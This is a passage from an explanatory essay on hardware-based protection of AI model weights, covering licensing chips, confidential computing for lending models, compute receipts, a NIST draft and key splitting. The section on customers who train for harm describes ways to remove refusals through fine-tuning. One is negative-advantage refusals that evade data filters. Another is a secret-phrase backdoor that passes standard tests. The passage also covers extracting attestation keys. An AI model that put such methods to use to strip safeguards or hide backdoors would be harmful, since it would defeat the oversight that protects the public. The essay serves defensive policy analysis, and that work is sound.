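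One remedy is to make the chip stop working unless the owner keeps renewing its license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as "offline licensing". For example, the owner could sign a license allowing one machine to generate 10 million tokens. The machine checks the signature, counts the tokens and stops at the limit. At 2,000 tokens per second, a thief would have at most 83 minutes of use. Each license needs its own serial number, and the machine has to record which ones it has used, or the thief could reuse a license.

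Short licenses limit how much time a thief has, but they also make honest customers depend on the owner. If the licensing service fails for two hours, every machine with an 83-minute license stops. Longer licenses avoid such interruptions but give a thief more time. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the original flexHEG proposal, suggests that chips could stop working unless they receive a software update about every three months. That rule alone could give a thief almost three months of use, unless the enclosure detected tampering first.

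### Customers who train a model for harm

An authorized customer can misuse a model without stealing anything. A service such as Tinker lets users train a model on text they choose, and some could train it to answer requests it used to refuse. Researchers showed in 2025 that a modest amount of fine-tuning, even through commercial services that screened the training data, could remove many of a model's refusals while leaving its abilities largely intact. The defenses they tested helped but did not fully solve the problem. Removing dangerous material from the original training data protected models against harmful retraining better than teaching them to refuse, but a user could still supply the missing facts in a prompt.

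Screening the customer's text is not enough, because the commands also control the direction of training. In reinforcement learning, a negative advantage makes the model less likely to produce a piece of text. A customer could train the model to refuse less often by sending polite refusals with negative advantages, and a filter that searched the text for dangerous content would find none.

Testing the model after fine-tuning is a better check. The secure processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could enforce it by blocking a model from running until it had passed a required test. But a customer could train the model to behave well unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, and a standard test would probably miss that. The developer would still need to monitor how the customer used the model.

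### Lending a model to an untrusted site

Some customers want to run a model on their own machines, for instance because the law requires their data to stay in the country. Normally the developer has to give them the weights. Hardware that hides the weights could let the developer lend them the model instead.

Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early demonstration by the institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, and the French security company Mithril. Their software put a model inside an Intel TEE on the borrower's computer. The borrower could use the model but not read its weights. The lender received a trustworthy count of the borrower's computing use and had an off-switch that the borrower couldn't remove. The institute suggested that the United States could lend advanced models to its allies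 this way.

The demonstration ran on ordinary processors, which were too slow for practical use. The institute also warned that some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. That warning proved justified in 2025, when researchers used cheap equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel servers.

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for lending models. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) explains that the lender encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that the borrower's machine must meet. When the borrower starts the model, a "key broker" sends a random challenge that the machine's chips must include in their signed attestation, so an old attestation fails. The broker checks the attestation and, if it passes, releases the decryption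 key, much like the key services that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the borrower's program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation data and a placeholder key. The 91 automated tests check the software's logic but skip the GPU's cryptography. The standard can't distinguish a statement signed by a real chip from one signed with a key that an attacker extracted from a chip.

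The lender can withdraw access later, but refusing to send the key again doesn't erase a copy already on the borrower's machine. For withdrawal to work, the protected program must renew its permission regularly and delete the key and weights if the renewal fails.

Petrie and colleagues would build such restrictions into the accelerators. If a training run exceeded a set amount of computation, the secure processors would release the finished weights only in a form that other approved chips could decrypt. The developer could choose particular customers' chips. It could also let any flexHEG chip run the model, so that anyone could use it freely but nobody could remove its safeguards without approval. At present, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop others from removing its safeguards.

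Each secure processor would attach a "receipt" to its results recording how much computation had gone into them. If one chip had used 3 × 10²⁰ operations on a gradient and another had used 2 × 10²⁰, the chip that combined the gradients would issue a receipt for 5 × 10²⁰ and continue the count. The processors could then block any step that would exceed an agreed limit, or pause training at a certain point until the model passed a safety test.

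Petrie and colleagues acknowledge some loopholes. A developer could hide extra computation in the training data, as in distillation, where another model's computation produced the answers in the data. A developer could also split a large model into parts that seldom communicate, so that each part looks like a small model. The chips can't correct for computation they didn't record, so regulators would still have to inspect the data and ask developers about their training runs.

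### What NIST's draft recommends

In a July 2026 draft, Guo and Tomlinson observe that AI data centers lack established security standards, and they lay the groundwork for future guidelines. They recommend confidential computing as one layer of protection, together with a hardware root of trust, a fixed security component that checks a machine's software before it runs. They also call for "zero trust", meaning that every user, device and program must continuously prove its identity and permissions, even inside the network.

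The draft also recommends that data centers log users' requests and the model's responses to detect distillation, and that a person approve critical steps, such as putting a new model into service. It mentions that some high-security data centers could limit the rate at which data leaves.

These measures are sensible, but they require much less than unreadable weights. The draft doesn't require accelerators to hide weights from the model's own developer, and it leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a related project. It would be voluntary for private companies.

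### Objections

Encrypted models would give great power to whoever holds the keys. A company or government could decide which countries may run the best models and cut off any country at will. Petrie and colleagues discuss this danger mainly as it applies to governments. The chips they propose would accept new rules only if several independent parties had signed them, and owners could inspect the whole design. Owners could also return at any time to a minimal set of rules that limited only the size of a cluster. Petrie and colleagues add that a government could already get similar control by licensing cloud companies and ordering them to monitor their customers.

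These are good answers to the fear that one government might misuse the rules. They are less convincing when a developer holds all the keys to its own model, because the hardware doesn't require it to share them. Any requirement to share control would have to come from law or from the developer's investors and partners.

Hiding the weights could also reduce outside scrutiny, though O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware could let auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. Petrie and colleagues propose a version much like Pour Demain's clean room, which might release only a pass or fail verdict. Such a verdict would not help much if a researcher were looking for problems nobody expected. Inside the company, an employee who suspected that colleagues had trained a hidden loyalty into the model could no longer quietly examine a checkpoint. It would help if someone outside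 the company could also approve new tests.

If the owner lost the keys, they would lose the model, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The usual precaution is to split the key into pieces, so that a few people together can restore it. Suppose the key is 7. The owner picks a random slope, such as 4, draws the line `y = 7 + 4x` and gives three people its heights at `x` = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two people can reconstruct the line and find that it starts at 7, but one person can't tell which line it is. If the owner wants to require any three of five people, a curve works the same way. If each of the five has an independent 1% chance of losing their piece, the chance of losing the key is about 1 in 100,000. The pieces should be combined only inside a protected chip, because otherwise the people restoring the key could read it.

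False confidence is a more serious problem. A developer might see 91 successful tests or a valid attestation report and conclude that its weights are safe anywhere. If it then puts the model at 50 sites, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of a successful physical attack, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 39%. Keeping the model at one well-guarded site without special hardware could easily be safer. The hardware reduces risk most clearly at sites that would have held the weights anyway. A developer that uses it to put the model at new sites should count each one as an added risk.

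The money and engineering time might also do more good elsewhere. Rivals already learn a lot by training their own models on a model's answers, which is called distillation. Developers can limit outgoing data, restrict staff access and improve their filters now, while new chips take years, so these measures should come first. But O'Gara and colleagues argue that the long development time means research must start before the need is obvious. Outsiders who can distill released models also still have a reason to steal the ones a developer keeps for internal use, which they can't distill. A developer may keep a model internal precisely because it is too dangerous to release.
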